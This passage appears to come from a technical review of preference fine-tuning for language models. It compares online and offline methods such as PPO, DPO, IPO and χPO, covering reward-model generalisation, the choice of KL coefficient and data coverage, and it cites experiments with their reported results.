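When Ivison and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback labels fixed but replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the trained model's score on GSM8K word problems rose from 53% to 58%, and its overall average rose from 62.2 to 62.8. PPO can also train on unlabelled prompts, which offline DPO cannot use. Running PPO on GSM8K's own training questions with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the score from the starting model's 46% to 62%. But a set of mixed maths, coding and chat prompts did not improve overall performance, so extra prompts helped only when they closely matched the test.

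A smaller check on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gave the same ordering. DPO averaged 64.1, PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model 64.9, and PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model 65.8.

### The same optimizer in both arms

PPO and DPO differ in too many ways for these comparisons to isolate the effect of fresh responses. Swamy and colleagues removed most of the differences by using DPO in both the online and offline arms, with the same starting checkpoint, preference data, hyperparameters and number of gradient steps. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. The reward model was the same network with one extra layer that outputs a score. In the online arm, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the training pair.

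Online DPO clearly beat offline DPO across three random seeds, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, by more than a second pass over the offline pairs did. Nearly tripling the number of posts, all with proxy labels, barely helped. This counts against the idea that extra data make optimization easier even when they add no new information.

Online DPO still trained on pairs with much larger gaps in reward-model score. If those scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of 25 summaries are about 3.9 standard deviations apart on average, while two random summaries are about 1.1 apart. Some of online DPO's lead may therefore come from how its pairs were chosen rather than from generating new ones.

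In the most informative experiment, Swamy and colleagues came closer to the theory's assumptions. They replaced the original human comparisons, which covered summaries from many different models, with pairs written by the starting model and labelled by GPT-4o. One round of online DPO from the same starting model then performed about as well as offline DPO, as the theory predicts. A round of online DPO on top of the offline DPO model still raised the win rate, but that round penalized KL divergence from the offline DPO model, so by Kim and colleagues' argument it allowed more total movement from π0.

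### Why a reward may be easier to learn than a policy

Xiong and colleagues guessed that a reward model generalizes better than a policy trained on the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues tested this with three kinds of scoring model built on the same network. The first gave the finished summary a single score, the second added up the log-probabilities of its words, as a policy must, and the third was an ordinary DPO model, which also subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities. On held-out human comparisons, the single-score model was the most accurate and the DPO model the least. The ranking was the same when each model was used to pick the best of a large enough set of new summaries.

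They explain this with a gap between generation and verification, because recognizing a good summary may be simpler than writing one. If simpler functions take fewer examples to learn, a reward model needs fewer comparisons than a policy of the same size, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking summaries as one of equal size, and a much larger one was no better. Ivison and colleagues' result suggests that a larger reward model can help in maths, perhaps because checking a calculation takes more ability than judging a summary.

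Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the target policy's probability for each next token depends on how promising its continuations are, as measured by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways π0 might finish the response. A reward based on one simple property of the finished text can therefore produce a complicated policy.

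They prove that, on a two-token task where the reward depends on only k of d features, a reward model can reach a squared error of about k·log d/n from n comparisons, while no DPO-style estimator can do better than about d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 50, the reward model needs roughly a third as many comparisons to reach the same error. That ratio of k to d is in line with one earlier estimate for real reward models.

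The theorem doesn't show that a practical estimator beats DPO. Its fast rate belongs to an estimator that searches over subsets of features, which is computationally infeasible with a thousand features. The practical estimator has an error guarantee of √(k·log d/n). The lower limit on DPO's error applies only once n reaches about d², or a million comparisons in the example. At that size, the practical estimator's guaranteed error is about 0.019, far above DPO's limit of 0.001.

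Shi and colleagues also tested a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of safety and quality. The reward model predicted preferences more accurately than the DPO model, most clearly when comparisons were scarce. This fits the argument, although GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the datasets were small.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika et al., 2024) had reached a related conclusion for linear rewards and policies with different numbers of features. As Shi and colleagues restate the bounds, the error after n comparisons is about √(d_R/n) for the reward-model route and d_P/n for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. With 100 reward features and 1,000 policy features, DPO's bound is worse below 10,000 comparisons and better above. This kind of advantage for the reward-model route would disappear with enough data.

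### When a model cannot represent its target

The bounds also assume that the true reward is among the candidates. Shi and colleagues worked out what happens, with unlimited comparisons and exact optimization, when the candidate reward models don't include the true reward, the candidate policies don't include the optimal policy, or both.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent π* | Result |
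|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reward-model route and DPO tie |
| Yes | No | Reward-model route at least as good |
| No | Yes | DPO at least as good |
| No | No, and the two classes match | Reward-model route and offline DPO tie |
| No | No, and the classes differ | Either can win |

In the second row, even online DPO with a sophisticated sampling scheme can fail to catch up. In the fourth row, online DPO can beat both others, but this advantage again depends on new labels, because in that analysis online DPO gets its labels from the true preferences.

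Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give a small example of the second row. Responses 1, 2 and 3 have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the starting policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable weight, which can make response 1 more likely only by making response 2 less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. DPO correctly learns that response 1 is better than response 3 and makes it more likely, which makes response 2, the best response, less likely. At β = 1, average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. Adjusting the same weight to maximize the KL-regularized objective directly, using the true reward, raises average reward to about 2.42.

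The example has enough data, and π0 gives every response a substantial probability. DPO fails because it fits its one weight to the comparisons in the dataset, regardless of how much they matter to the final policy. If most pairs had compared responses 1 and 2, DPO would have moved the weight in the right direction. Reinforcement learning counts each error in proportion to how often the policy would produce that response.

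Gopalan and colleagues built a corrected offline loss with extra variables that absorb whatever the policy cannot express. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 39.3% of a set of hard multiple-choice questions with the corrected loss and 27.1% with DPO, compared with 25.4% before training. They did not test PPO, so we don't know how much of PPO's lead the correction would remove. But the result suggests that some of the online advantage comes from a weakness of DPO that better offline training could fix.

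### Drift onto responses outside the data

The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so it doesn't directly limit the probability of any other response. Xu, Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three possible responses. The starting policy π0 generates each of the first two half the time and never generates the third, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. The DPO loss is minimized whenever the second response has probability zero, even if the policy generates the third 90% of the time. PPO's objective rules out that policy, because its KL penalty covers the responses the policy generates and is infinite if π0 never generates one of them.

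The example shows which policies minimize the loss, not which one training would find. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, however, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 11% to 23%. The learned reward model also overrated some responses outside the data, but PPO's penalty kept their probability low.

Tang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models. The winning responses in the dataset became less likely during training, most of all in the offline runs, and the probability of the losing ones presumably fell further. Offline training lowered its loss while shifting probability towards responses that nobody had compared.

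Drift can't fully explain the gap, since Swamy and colleagues point out that adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO, as HyPO does, narrows it without closing it. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, show that DPO and IPO also move the model on prompts where the starting policy was already ideal. Training on an imperfect proxy with a KL penalty can do the same, so this flaw may hurt both online and offline training.

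### Which explanations the bounds could absorb

The advantage of reward models is the easiest of the three explanations to fit into the theory. In the linear setting of Xiong and colleagues, the reward and the policy share the same d weights, and Shi and colleagues confirm that learning a reward model first and training the policy directly then need equally many comparisons. A bound with separate parameter counts for rewards and policies, like that of Nika and colleagues, would predict a gain from proxy labels without contradicting the claim that they add no information, because the reward-model route would waste less of the information in the original labels. This explanation also has the best evidence of the three, since reward models were more accurate than policies at judging responses in the experiments of Tang, Swamy, Shi and their colleagues.

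Drift partly fits the theory. The offline bound of Xiong and colleagues holds for a pessimistic learner, so it doesn't cover plain DPO, which is not pessimistic. A theory of plain DPO would need a worse coverage term, which would make online training with a proxy look better by comparison.

The bounds assume an exact optimizer, so they leave out optimization error. Tang and colleagues' policies, including the online ones, ranked pairs of their own responses no better than chance, although the exact target policy would rank them correctly. Xu, Fu and colleagues found larger effects on programming problems, where test cases supply nearly perfect labels and no proxy is involved. On the APPS benchmark, iterative DPO lowered a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model's success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 34.2%, and basic PPO lowered it to 18.0%. Normalizing the training signal and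 using larger batches raised PPO's result to 42.3% with the same rewards and objective, a 24-point difference that the bounds don't account for.

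## Does the gap depend on the KL coefficient as predicted?

Most of the comparisons so far used a fixed KL coefficient, β, of 0.1 or 0.05. The second prediction is that online training's lead widens as β falls, given the same number of true labels.

Experimenters mostly report true reward or win rate, which, unlike suboptimality, leave out the KL penalty. A smaller β can improve these measures by letting the policy move further towards better responses, but it can also worsen them by magnifying errors in the reward estimate. We therefore have to restate the prediction in terms of true reward before we can test it.

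### The best β depends on the quality of the data

The derivation starts from the result of Zhao and colleagues that suboptimality is at most of order E²/β, where E² is the mean squared error of the reward estimate. Let R(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and let π_c be any policy we want to compare against. The target policy has the highest value of the objective J, so J(π_c) exceeds J(π̂), the value for the trained policy, by at most E²/β. Writing out J as R − β·KL on both sides gives

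R(π_c) − R(π̂) ≤ β·KL(π_c‖π0) + E²/β − β·KL(π̂‖π0)

The last term only lowers the bound, so we can drop it:

R(π_c) − R(π̂) ≤ β·KL + E²/β

Here KL is the comparator's distance from the reference policy. The first term comes from the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference, and the second comes from reward errors. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at β = E/√KL, where the bound is 2E√KL.

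Better data favour a smaller β. For a comparator at a KL divergence of 10 and E² = 0.01 (a typical error of 0.1 on rewards between 0 and 1), the best β is about 0.032 and the bound is 0.63. If better data reduce E² to 0.0025, the best β falls to about 0.016 and the bound to 0.32.

| β | Bound, E² = 0.01 | Bound, E² = 0.0025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.032 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
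| 0.016 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.005 | 2.05 | 0.55 | 1.50 |

If the middle columns stand for offline and online data, the difference between them is 0.0075/β, which grows as β falls. This difference is only a guide, since both columns are upper bounds, and a bound above 1 is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Still, the table suggests that as β decreases, true reward should rise and then fall for both kinds of training, and that it should peak at a smaller β with online training.

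The calculation simplifies by treating E² as independent of β. Zhao and colleagues average the squared error over responses from a policy between the trained policy and the target policy, and that policy changes with β. As β falls, the policy generates more responses that offline data cover poorly, so the offline E² should rise. If it rises in inverse proportion to β, from 0.01 at β = 0.1, the best offline β is about 0.058 instead of 0.032. An online learner keeps labelling the responses its policy generates, so its E² should rise less.

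Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show how badly the simplification can fail. In their example, π0 writes a response with reward 0.5 half the time. It also writes two rare responses, each with probability 1/2,000. One has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which. All other responses have reward 0. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons has a 14% chance of containing neither rare response. The learner then has no evidence to choose between them and may pick the wrong one. The table shows what DPO's policy does in that case.

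| β | Share of the worthless rare response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 |

At β = 0.05 the trained model is much worse than the model it started from. An online learner would soon recover. If each new pair contains one response from the model and one from π0, nearly half the pairs compare the worthless response with the decent one, and a few hundred labels would reveal the mistake. At β = 1 the model hardly ever writes the worthless response, so new labels would make almost no difference. This difference is the reason for the second prediction.

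Careful tuning also helps in this example, since a β of about 0.15 still gives a reward of 0.47. Huang and colleagues describe a more complex case in which no β works for DPO. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak for offline training because it lets a policy put high probability on responses the data contain no information about.

Their alternative, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces the logarithm of π(a|x)/π0(a|x) with the ratio plus its logarithm, which amounts to adding a second penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. That divergence measures how much a reward error under π0 can grow when the policy changes. With both penalties, the best policy raises a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + 1/β, compared with exp(1/β) under the KL penalty alone. At β = 0.05 these limits are 21 and 485 million. In the example, a policy trained with χPO would produce the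 worthless response at most about 2% of the time.

Huang and colleagues prove a bound for χPO with the same trade-off as the derivation above. One term is proportional to β times a coverage coefficient, and another to the estimation error divided by β. The estimation error is measured on responses from π0, so it doesn't grow as the policy moves away from π0.

### Offline training with a smaller β

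Huang and colleagues also tested both methods on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained offline to summarize Reddit posts. They ran each setting with three random seeds, and GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
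| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

DPO lost 41 points after a single pass when β was reduced by a factor of ten. This agrees with the prediction that reward errors dominate when β is small. But χPO, trained on the same comparisons, lost only six points, so the collapse was avoidable with offline data alone. Researchers who use plain DPO as their only offline method at small β would credit online labels with an improvement that a different offline penalty also provides.

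*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* sweeps β more widely, with seven values each for DPO, IPO and SLiC on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each run made one pass over 92,000 pairs of summaries. As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three losses. The runs that moved furthest from the starting model performed best only a quarter of the way through the pass. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters showed the same pattern on Anthropic's dialogue data for DPO and SLiC, the only losses tested there.

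The rise and fall matches the derivation, but the win rates come from only 256 prompts, so each model's has a standard error of about three points. We also can't tell from the sweep whether the best β depends on data quality, since every run used the same dataset.

A single β may not suit every pair in offline data, because the reward estimate is better for some pairs than for others. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) lets β vary from pair to pair. Its method, ε-DPO, estimates how the model would rank a pair if β were slightly smaller or larger. It does this with little extra computation by moving the current model's word scores slightly further from the reference model's scores for a smaller β, or slightly closer for a larger one. The method then lowers β for a pair if a smaller value would separate the winner from the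 loser more clearly, and raises β if a larger value would. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

If the closed form for the target policy held exactly, this rule would lower β for pairs that the model already ranked correctly relative to π0 and raise it for those it ranked wrongly. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in their measurements, where the model was less confident on the pairs that would get a larger β. A larger β also increases a pair's influence on the update, so the method works partly by giving more weight to confusing examples, which has little to do with how far the policy may move.

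Starting from Llama 3 8B, ε-DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, it scored 36.7% and DPO scored 32.6%. Lee and colleagues took the DPO figures from an earlier paper, so some of the gap may come from differences in tuning.

Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters was also trained at β = 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and win rate was plotted against KL divergence. ε-DPO's best result was better than DPO's. TR-DPO, which repeatedly replaces the reference policy with newer versions of the model, moved further from the starting model and did worse than ε-DPO at equal KL divergence. This is evidence against loosening the penalty equally for every pair, but all of these methods trained offline.

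### The coefficient in the loss and the distance reached

The sweeps vary the β in the loss, but the theory's predictions depend on the final policy. That policy matches the one the theory assumes for a given β only if training converges, which is rarely practical at small β. To represent a reward difference of 1, DPO has to make the two log-ratios differ by 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1 and 200 at β = 0.005. A short run stops long before the difference reaches 200.

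The optimizer also matters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* used RMSProp, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Multiplying the loss gradient by a smaller β therefore hardly changes the size of the first steps, but the loss flattens out later. In a run of fixed length, a small β then mainly lets the model keep moving, and the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far it gets.

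Their results show that model size and the choice of loss function also affect the distance from the starting model. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much larger KL divergence than the bigger models, and IPO generally stayed closer to the starting model than DPO did. Huang and colleagues found that χPO also stayed much closer than DPO at the same β. Their table shows an effect of training length as well, with DPO at β = 0.05 losing 18 points between the first pass and the fourth.

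The measured distance depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The theory uses an average over the trained model's responses, but Lee and colleagues averaged over the reference policy's responses when they tracked progress within a training run. In the example with responses A, B and C, the target policy at β = 0.1 is at a distance of 2.8 by the first measure and 5.3 by the second. The second measure is also less sensitive to behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows, such as the worthless rare response above.

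### Online training with a smaller β

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) has the most extreme online sweep. They trained Qwen3 models to write short stories. Their gold evaluator, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes on pairs of stories, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They trained smaller judges on the gold evaluator's labels. At every training step the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, one of these fixed judges compared them, and DPO ran on the result, so the training was online with proxy labels.

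They tried β = 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002 and rated the models on an Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The peak gold rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1122 at β = 0.002. With a gap of 765 points, the gold evaluator should prefer the β = 0.002 model's stories about 99% of the time. The rating did not rise with every reduction in β, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The smallest value gave the best result, so the optimum may lie below the range they tested.

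The recorded KL values rose from 0.061 to 0.887 between the two extremes of the sweep, but they are unreliable measures of divergence. Raychev and colleagues smoothed them before saving them, and some of the saved values are negative, which a true KL divergence can't be. The paper also describes the estimator as working token by token. If the saved values are per-token averages, the divergence for a 1,000-token story would be about a thousand times larger. The sweep therefore shows which β did better but doesn't give a reliable reward-KL curve.

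The runs also ended after only 260 steps, and in the longer runs at β = 0.02 the best ratings often came later. In one of those, with a judge that reasons before answering, the policy's score from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. A small β should cause this over-optimization sooner, but 260 steps may not have been enough to show it.

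Gold ratings can also hide a loss of variety. In one of the main runs, 94% of the stories from the best-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. The gold evaluator and the judges are all Qwen3 models and may share a bias toward such stories.

Other results from Raychev and colleagues bear on the E² term in the derivation. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but judges that answered directly produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. Error measured on old data is evidently a poor guide to the error that matters for the bound, which is the error on the responses that a changing policy writes.

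A larger judge also helped. A 4-billion-parameter policy averaged a rating of 1630 over its five best checkpoints with a 14-billion-parameter judge that answered directly, and 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter one. According to the derivation, the better judge should also have a smaller best β. Raychev and colleagues did not vary judge size and β together, so their experiment can't confirm this.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller sweep with a different outcome in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds with DEPO, an online method that adds an exploration bonus to DPO. The same reward model labelled the new pairs and scored the final models. The table gives results on the AlpacaEval prompts.

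| β | Win rate, round 1 | Win rate, round 3 | Average reward, round 1 | Average reward, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80.5% | 92.3% | −5.77 | 0.59 |
| 0.03 | 80.2% | 92.8% | −5.61 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 78.9% | 92.1% | −5.82 | 0.50 |

The intermediate value of β was best after three rounds and also on GSM8K, where it scored 78.4%, against 77.3% at β = 0.1 and 77.8% at β = 0.01. The derivation predicts a peak in the middle, but the differences on the AlpacaEval prompts are about as large as the error margins in the paper's main results (0.4 points for the win rate and 0.2 for the average reward). The results therefore suggest that β made little difference over a tenfold range. Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of the exploration bonus along with β to keep their product constant, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of β.

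The first round can roughly substitute for an offline arm, because its pairs should come from the starting model or something very close to it. Between rounds one and three, the win rate rose by 11.8 points at β = 0.1, 12.6 at β = 0.03 and 13.2 at β = 0.01, so later rounds helped slightly more at smaller β, as predicted. But average reward rose by 6.36, 6.27 and 6.32, which shows no such trend. Average reward is the better measure here because win rates above 90% have little room to rise. The later rounds also used three times as many labels in total, so even a clear trend would not have shown that online labels were more useful than offline ones.

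### Why the gap itself remains untested

None of these experiments varied β over the same set of values for both online and offline training, so the prediction that the gap widens as β falls has not been tested directly. Tang and colleagues tried three values of β offline but pooled the results, and they kept β at 0.1 online.

Offline DPO collapsed at β = 0.005 in the experiment of Huang and colleagues, while the online runs of Raychev and colleagues kept improving down to 0.002. The theory predicts this pattern, but the two sweeps differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it. One group trained an older 1-billion-parameter model on summaries and the other a newer Qwen3 model on stories. They used different judges, and no one knows how the KL distances compare. The online runs also got their labels from a fixed proxy, so even a real difference between the sweeps could have come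 from DPO's weaknesses offline.

Existing reward-KL curves might substitute for experiments that vary β. If runs at different β fall on the same curve, as Gao and colleagues found for PPO, then lowering β only moves a run further along that curve, and the gap should widen as KL divergence grows. No one has shown that both arms of an online-offline comparison behave this way. Tang and colleagues also used proxy labels in the online arm, so their curves could at best show how the gap changes when online training adds no new information.

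A direct test would start the online and offline arms from the same model, give them equal numbers of labels from one gold reward model, and train each at perhaps four values of β from 0.1 down to 0.003. With three seeds, that makes 24 runs, a modest number for a model of a few billion parameters. The experimenter would have to tune the learning rate and training length separately for each arm and record the KL divergence over whole responses. Including an offline method such as χPO would show how much of any gap comes from DPO's collapse at small β.

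The answer would also depend on whether the experimenter compares the two arms at the same β or at each arm's best β in the grid. In the table of bounds, the gap is 0.47 if both arms use β = 0.016, but about 0.32 if each uses its best β. The first figure matches the theoretical prediction, which compares online and offline training at the same β. A developer would care more about the second, since offline training doesn't have to use the β that suits online data.

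## Does data coverage explain the gap?

The third prediction is that when training data cover the target policy well, offline training does as well as online training and the order of the data does not matter. Tang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by recording an online run with proxy labels and training a second model on the recording.

### Replaying an online run

Tang and colleagues saved all 128,000 pairs from an online run with the IPO loss, along with the proxy's labels. They then trained a second model, starting from the same checkpoint, on only the saved pairs. They borrowed this design from earlier reinforcement-learning experiments in which one agent acts and another learns passively from the same stream of experience.

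When the second model trained on the pairs in their original order, its training statistics stayed within about 0.1% of the online run's for most of the run, and the two final policies performed similarly. Leaving out just one or two batches made the learning curves diverge sharply.

Tang and colleagues then shuffled the pairs at random and trained again. The shuffled dataset contained the same prompts, responses and labels, so it covered the target policy exactly as well as the unshuffled one. On summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, the shuffled replay did little better than offline training on the original human-collected pairs, and online training kept a clear lead at equal KL divergence. Poor tuning is an unlikely cause, because the shuffled results pool several learning rates and values of β. On Chat Arena, the shuffled replay came much closer to the online run.

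As Tang and colleagues shuffled the pairs more thoroughly, quality at a given KL divergence stayed constant at first and then dropped significantly. So the pairs have to come from a recent policy, but not necessarily the current one.

Replacing IPO with the Best-of-2 loss almost eliminated the gap between the shuffled replay and the online run, and the two matched over the range of KL divergence that the runs reached. Enlarging the policy to 11 billion parameters also shrank this gap substantially on two of three tasks, far more than it shrank the gap between online training and ordinary offline training.

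### What the replay test refutes

In the theory, two learners trained on the same pairs reach the same policy, whatever order they see the pairs in. Tang and colleagues count the replay result as evidence against the data-coverage hypothesis, and they are right that coverage alone can't explain a difference between two runs on the same data. But the result is just as much evidence against the assumption of an exact optimizer, and it may also be evidence against the assumption that the learner's reward class contains the true reward.

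The optimizer matters because real training takes small steps and stops early. The last batches strongly influence the final policy. In the online run, which used each pair once, these batches came from a nearly finished policy, while in the shuffled run they were a random sample of the whole recording, including pairs that the untrained model wrote.

The reward class matters because there can be no policy that reaches the IPO loss's target on every pair. Tang and colleagues' preference models only give which response is better, so the loss treats every label as certain and has the same target gap between log-ratios for every pair, which is 5 at β = 0.1. Suppose response C beats B and B beats A. Then C also beats A, but no policy can have a gap of 5 in all three pairs, because the gap between C and A is the sum of the other two. If all three pairs are equally common, the best compromise is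 a gap of 3.3 for each neighbouring pair and 6.7 for C and A. If the data never pairs C with A, the gaps are 5, 5 and 10. The best policy therefore depends on the mix of pairs. An online run trains mostly on A and B early on and mostly on B and C later, so it can fit each mix in turn, while a shuffled run has to fit the average.

DPO does not have this problem if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, because its target policy is then the same for any mix of pairs that covers all the responses. A replay with DPO and randomly sampled Bradley-Terry labels would therefore test the theory more cleanly. Larger policies narrowed the replay gap even though they can't satisfy the impossible gaps any better, so the impossible gaps can't be the whole explanation. The improvement suggests that the optimizer also contributes, or that small models can't fit 128,000 pairs at once.

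Coverage could still explain the gap, because the responses that need covering are the ones the current policy is likely to generate, and these change during training. In Kim and colleagues' theorem, coverage improves from round to round because the newest policy generates each batch. The saved pairs come from the policies in the online run, but the model trained on them in shuffled order passes through different policies. If it starts to generate a bad response that the online model never generated, nothing in the saved pairs corrects it. An online learner would soon sample that response and get a label for it.

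This reply defines coverage relative to a policy that changes during training. The coefficients D² and C* cannot measure coverage in this sense, because they depend only on the reference policy, the rewards and the target policy. Accepting the reply also means giving up the third prediction as stated, because a dataset fixed in advance cannot track the learner's policy as it changes.

### Which pairs help an offline learner?

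Tang and colleagues also replaced the offline dataset with new pairs generated at different stages of the online run and labeled by the gold model. Offline training on pairs from the final online policy barely improved on the starting model, though these pairs should have helped most if data from a better policy were enough to close the gap.

They found this hard to reconcile with the theory of IPO, in which the best policy improves on whatever policy generated the data. That result requires the data to contain every possible response, and they suggest that their data did not.

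The coverage bounds explain the gap better. Xiong and colleagues' bound requires the data to vary in the direction from the starting model towards the target policy. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the starting model writes A, the worst response, 70% of the time, so the learner mainly has to find out that A is worse than the others. The target policy at β = 0.2 can stand in for the online policy after 800 steps, and the one at β = 0.1 for the online policy after 4,000.

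| Source of the two responses | Pairs in the example that compare A with another response | Offline result in Tang and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the starting model | 42% | Hard to beat |
| Starting model and step 800 | 67% | About as good, depending on the task |
| Step 800 and step 4,000 | 6% | Worse |
| Both from step 4,000 | 0.1% | Barely better than the starting model |

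A strong policy hardly ever writes A, so its pairs contain almost no evidence against A. The example ranks the datasets in roughly the right order, but it wrongly predicts a clear advantage for mixing the starting model with step 800. The original pairs count as coming from the starting model because it had trained on all of them. Tang and colleagues conclude that at least one response in each pair should come from the starting model, or something close to it. The hybrid algorithm of Xiong and colleagues has the same effect because it draws one response in each new pair from π0.

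Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, that the quality of the winning response matters most. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback prompts, with five responses of different quality per prompt, as scored by a reward model. When the losing response was always the worst of the five, improving the winner from low to best quality raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the winner was always the best response, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% regardless of which response was the loser.

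They explain this with a formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when winners and losers are drawn independently:

π_DPO(a|x) ∝ π0(a|x)·(π_w(a|x)/π_l(a|x))^(1/β)

Here π_w and π_l are the distributions of winning and losing responses. If the two are nearly identical, the ratio is close to 1 everywhere and training has almost no effect. This fits the failure of Tang and colleagues' strongest dataset, in which both responses came from the same policy. It doesn't explain why pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 also did badly, since their winners were good and differed from their losers. That may be because the formula assumes an exact optimizer, or because Tang and colleagues' model was less than a tenth of the size.

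Pan and colleagues also replaced part of the data with pairs whose losing response came from the model being trained. With high-quality winning responses, replacing 10% of the data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2%. With low-quality winning responses, the gain was at most two points. They present this as a sign that good winning responses matter more than exposure to the model's own responses. But the 4.9-point gain from replacing a tenth of the data is larger than the 3.0 to 4.6 points they gained by widening the quality gap within pairs. It came with a drop of about two points on a truthfulness test.

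### Responses that no pair contains

A dataset can affect responses that it doesn't include. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of such a response unchanged, but the proof can't apply literally to a language model, because all its responses share the same weights. In a small simulation, Xu, Fu and colleagues had already seen DPO double the probability of a response outside the data. The question is whether these side effects help or harm.

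*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the reward is linear in features, DPO can raise the probability of the best response even though no pair contains it, while lowering the probability of every response in the data. The model only has to learn from the pairs which features are good. This may be why DPO often works even though the winning responses become less likely during training.

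The harmful case has the same setting as Xu, Fu and colleagues' example, with three responses, the third of which π0 never produces. DPO goes wrong here even if it learns the rewards in the data almost perfectly. Suppose it underestimates the rewards of the first two responses by 0.01 each. The loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the difference between those two rewards. At β = 0.1, the first two responses then receive 90.5% of the probability and the third receives 9.5%. At β = 0.02, the third receives 39%. In both cases the policy's KL divergence from π0 is infinite, so its value on the KL-regularized objective is minus infinity.

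Song and colleagues conclude that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that no policy can give any response more than a fixed multiple of its probability under π0. This would require π0 to give every possible response a reasonably high probability, which no language model does. For example, a 50-token response whose tokens each have probability one half has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

Methods that sample from the policy need less coverage because they measure the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the resulting policy stays within a KL divergence of 2R/β from π0, so coverage matters only for policies within that distance. Their suboptimality bound is proportional to the coverage coefficient for those policies, called the local coefficient, times the square root of the reward model's mean squared error.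 DPO's bound has the same form but uses the global coefficient, which is never smaller than the local one.

Unlike the bounds of Xiong and colleagues, this argument gives online training an advantage without any new preference labels, by applying the KL penalty in the right place. But the region described as "near the reference policy" can extend far from it. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the distance can be as large as 20, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local coefficient can then grow exponentially. The harmful case also shows only that a bad policy can fit the data, and ordinary training may never reach that policy.

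DPO sometimes shifts probability to responses outside its training data. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO and found that winning and losing responses both became less likely, so other responses must have become more likely. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraFeedback data, the winning responses became more likely and the losing ones less likely. Tajwar and colleagues think the larger model had more capacity to separate the two, and that UltraFeedback's pairs were easier to tell apart because models of different ability wrote them.

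### Adding unlabelled samples to DPO

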